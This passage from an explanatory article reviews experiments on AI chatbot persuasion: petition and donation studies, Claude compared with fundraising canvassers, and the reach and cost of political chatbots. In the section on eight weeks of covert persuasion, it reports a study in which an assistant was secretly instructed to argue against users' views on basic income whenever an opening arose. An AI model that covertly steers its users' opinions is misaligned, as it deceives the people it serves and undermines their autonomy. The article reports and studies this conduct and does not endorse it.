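The researchers explain the split with a distinction from political science between persuasion and mobilization. Persuasion changes the minds of people who disagree or are unsure, and mobilization gets people who already agree to act. In the petition experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it.

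The chatbot that changes opinions most may not be the one that gets the most people to act. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 50 of 100 people support a petition and 50 oppose it. One chatbot gives the opponents facts that move each of them from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale of support. Average support rises by 10 points, but nobody signs, because the opponents still oppose the petition. Another chatbot changes no opinions but helps supporters find a moment to sign, and 15 of them do. Giving these supporters more facts would add little, because they already accept the case.

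This explanation came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs testing. If it is right, facts could still lead to action, but they may work best on people who are too far from signing for one conversation to be enough. A campaign could use facts to win over opponents first and ask for their signatures later. The experiments didn't test this, because they measured signing immediately after a single conversation. The delay would have to be short, since most of the change in political opinion fades within months.

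### Facts about what a gift achieves

A donation experiment in the study comparing AI with expert persuaders seems to show the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

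Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, although the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' interval runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Compared with the canvassers, the AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points. It had a larger effect on the size of gifts, which were 12.9 pence higher on average among those who gave. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

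Claude was also prompted to use information, but to explain what an individual donation achieves, such as what a certain sum pays for, rather than to argue that child poverty is a serious problem. Such facts might work better because they address a supporter's likely doubt about whether a small gift makes any difference.

The evidence for this is thin. The donation experiment didn't compare different prompts, so Claude might have raised just as much with facts about child poverty or with no facts at all. Claude may also have done better than the canvassers because it wrote faster and at greater length. The second petition experiment compared the two kinds of information, and facts about what one person's action achieves were at most 4.4 points better at getting signatures than facts about the issue. They also did worse than helping people make a plan.

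In the first petition experiment, where no prompt was designed around the effect of a gift, the chatbots raised donations by only 4.9% of the bonus. But those chatbots were trying to get signatures, mostly for other organizations, and ran on older models. A proper test would give the same model both kinds of facts, in equal numbers, to use in appeals for the same charity.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

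The experiments described so far put people in a conversation with a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when the topic has to come up naturally. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks before the experiment began.

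For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when there was a natural opening, and at most once per conversation. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Velez and colleagues estimated how people would have voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the estimated vote by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a fuller scale of opinion, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert persuasion.

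One reason is that many people never heard the argument. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, even though they had chosen a subject that connects easily with work and money.

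The next table narrows the covert group in two steps.

| Comparison | Effect on opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to covert persuasion | 0.034 |
| People who heard the argument because of the assignment | 0.068 |
| The same, among people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

Each step roughly doubles the effect. This suggests that the gap is due partly to missed exposure and partly to fading, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. The 24-hour figure is only a rough guide, because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening.

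The remaining gap, a factor of about 2.5, may be because the covert assistant wrote so little about basic income. Its sentences naming basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open assistant. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a long conversation full of information. An instruction of this kind can shift opinion, since a similar one favouring social media moved it by 0.17 standard deviations when the researchers paid people to discuss that subject.

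If claims add up over time, people who heard the argument more often should have changed their minds more. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were not detectably more persuaded. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because the overall effect was so small that the experiment would probably have missed the difference even if the effect had risen in proportion to the number of conversations.

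A more forceful assistant might have persuaded more people, but users rated even this restrained one as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still used it about as much as the control group did during the experiment. A company that told its assistant to argue harder would probably lose more goodwill.

The experiment's result could be too low, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. But they also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would and could have made the result too high.

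### Who will talk politics with a chatbot unpaid?

A campaign can invite people to talk instead of waiting for an opening, but few accept. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a conversation with a chatbot on Meta's platforms. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 to take part, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. An earlier advertisement that offered no payment cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message.

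Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a campaign video. That comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would work as well in the real world as in their survey experiments, while the video would have only 1% of its survey effect. That 1% was the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave. At the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter.

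Chen and colleagues found chatbots and campaign videos about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The follow-up also used survey experiments, so it doesn't show how many people would agree to talk to a chatbot outside a study.

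Text messages reach people more directly. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, told NPR for *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If those figures are right, 0.5% to 2% of recipients exchange that many. The company has an incentive to report high numbers, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign where only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in contact with the chatbot for an hour or more.

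At the lower reply rate, a campaign that texts a million voters gets 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 long exchanges. If each exchange worked as well as the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain roughly 360 to 710 votes before any of the effect faded. This estimate is generous, because people's choice of candidate is usually harder to change than their opinion of an unfamiliar policy.

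The same arithmetic shows how much a higher claim count could add. In the 2025 UK study, the information prompt was 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt, so it would turn 500 votes into about 635. Doubling the reply rate would turn them into 1,000. Ben Tappin, who worked on the UK study, argues more generally in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

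Fewer people may reply to messages packed with claims. Convos, another AI texting company, advises campaigns to have their chatbots write one sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, according to NPR. That is far shorter than the 294-word replies that beat expert debaters. A campaign could open with a question and save its facts for people who answer, but nobody has published a test of how long unpaid voters would keep reading.

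People also bring up politics themselves, though not often. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics or social issues more broadly. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a survey of 1,892 people by Change Research, 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 68% expected to use news articles. Because so many people use chatbots, these small shares still add up to many conversations. But the people who start them are probably more interested in politics than most, and may have firmer opinions.

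### The dispute about real-world effects

Simon accepts that AI can persuade people and makes persuasion very cheap, but he argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. On this view, the experiments accurately measure what happens in a conversation but can't show how much influence AI will have.

Tadepalli goes further and says that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

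The election result is weak evidence about conversations. An advertisement made with AI can't answer objections or supply 37 claims on request. Polls are also wrong for many reasons, and an error of four points could easily hide a shift of a few tenths of a point. The influence operations are better evidence, but they failed because hardly anyone saw them, which supports Simon's narrower argument as much as Tadepalli's.

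Velez and colleagues think survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots can't force people into a persuasive conversation. But they add that even a small effect could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives.
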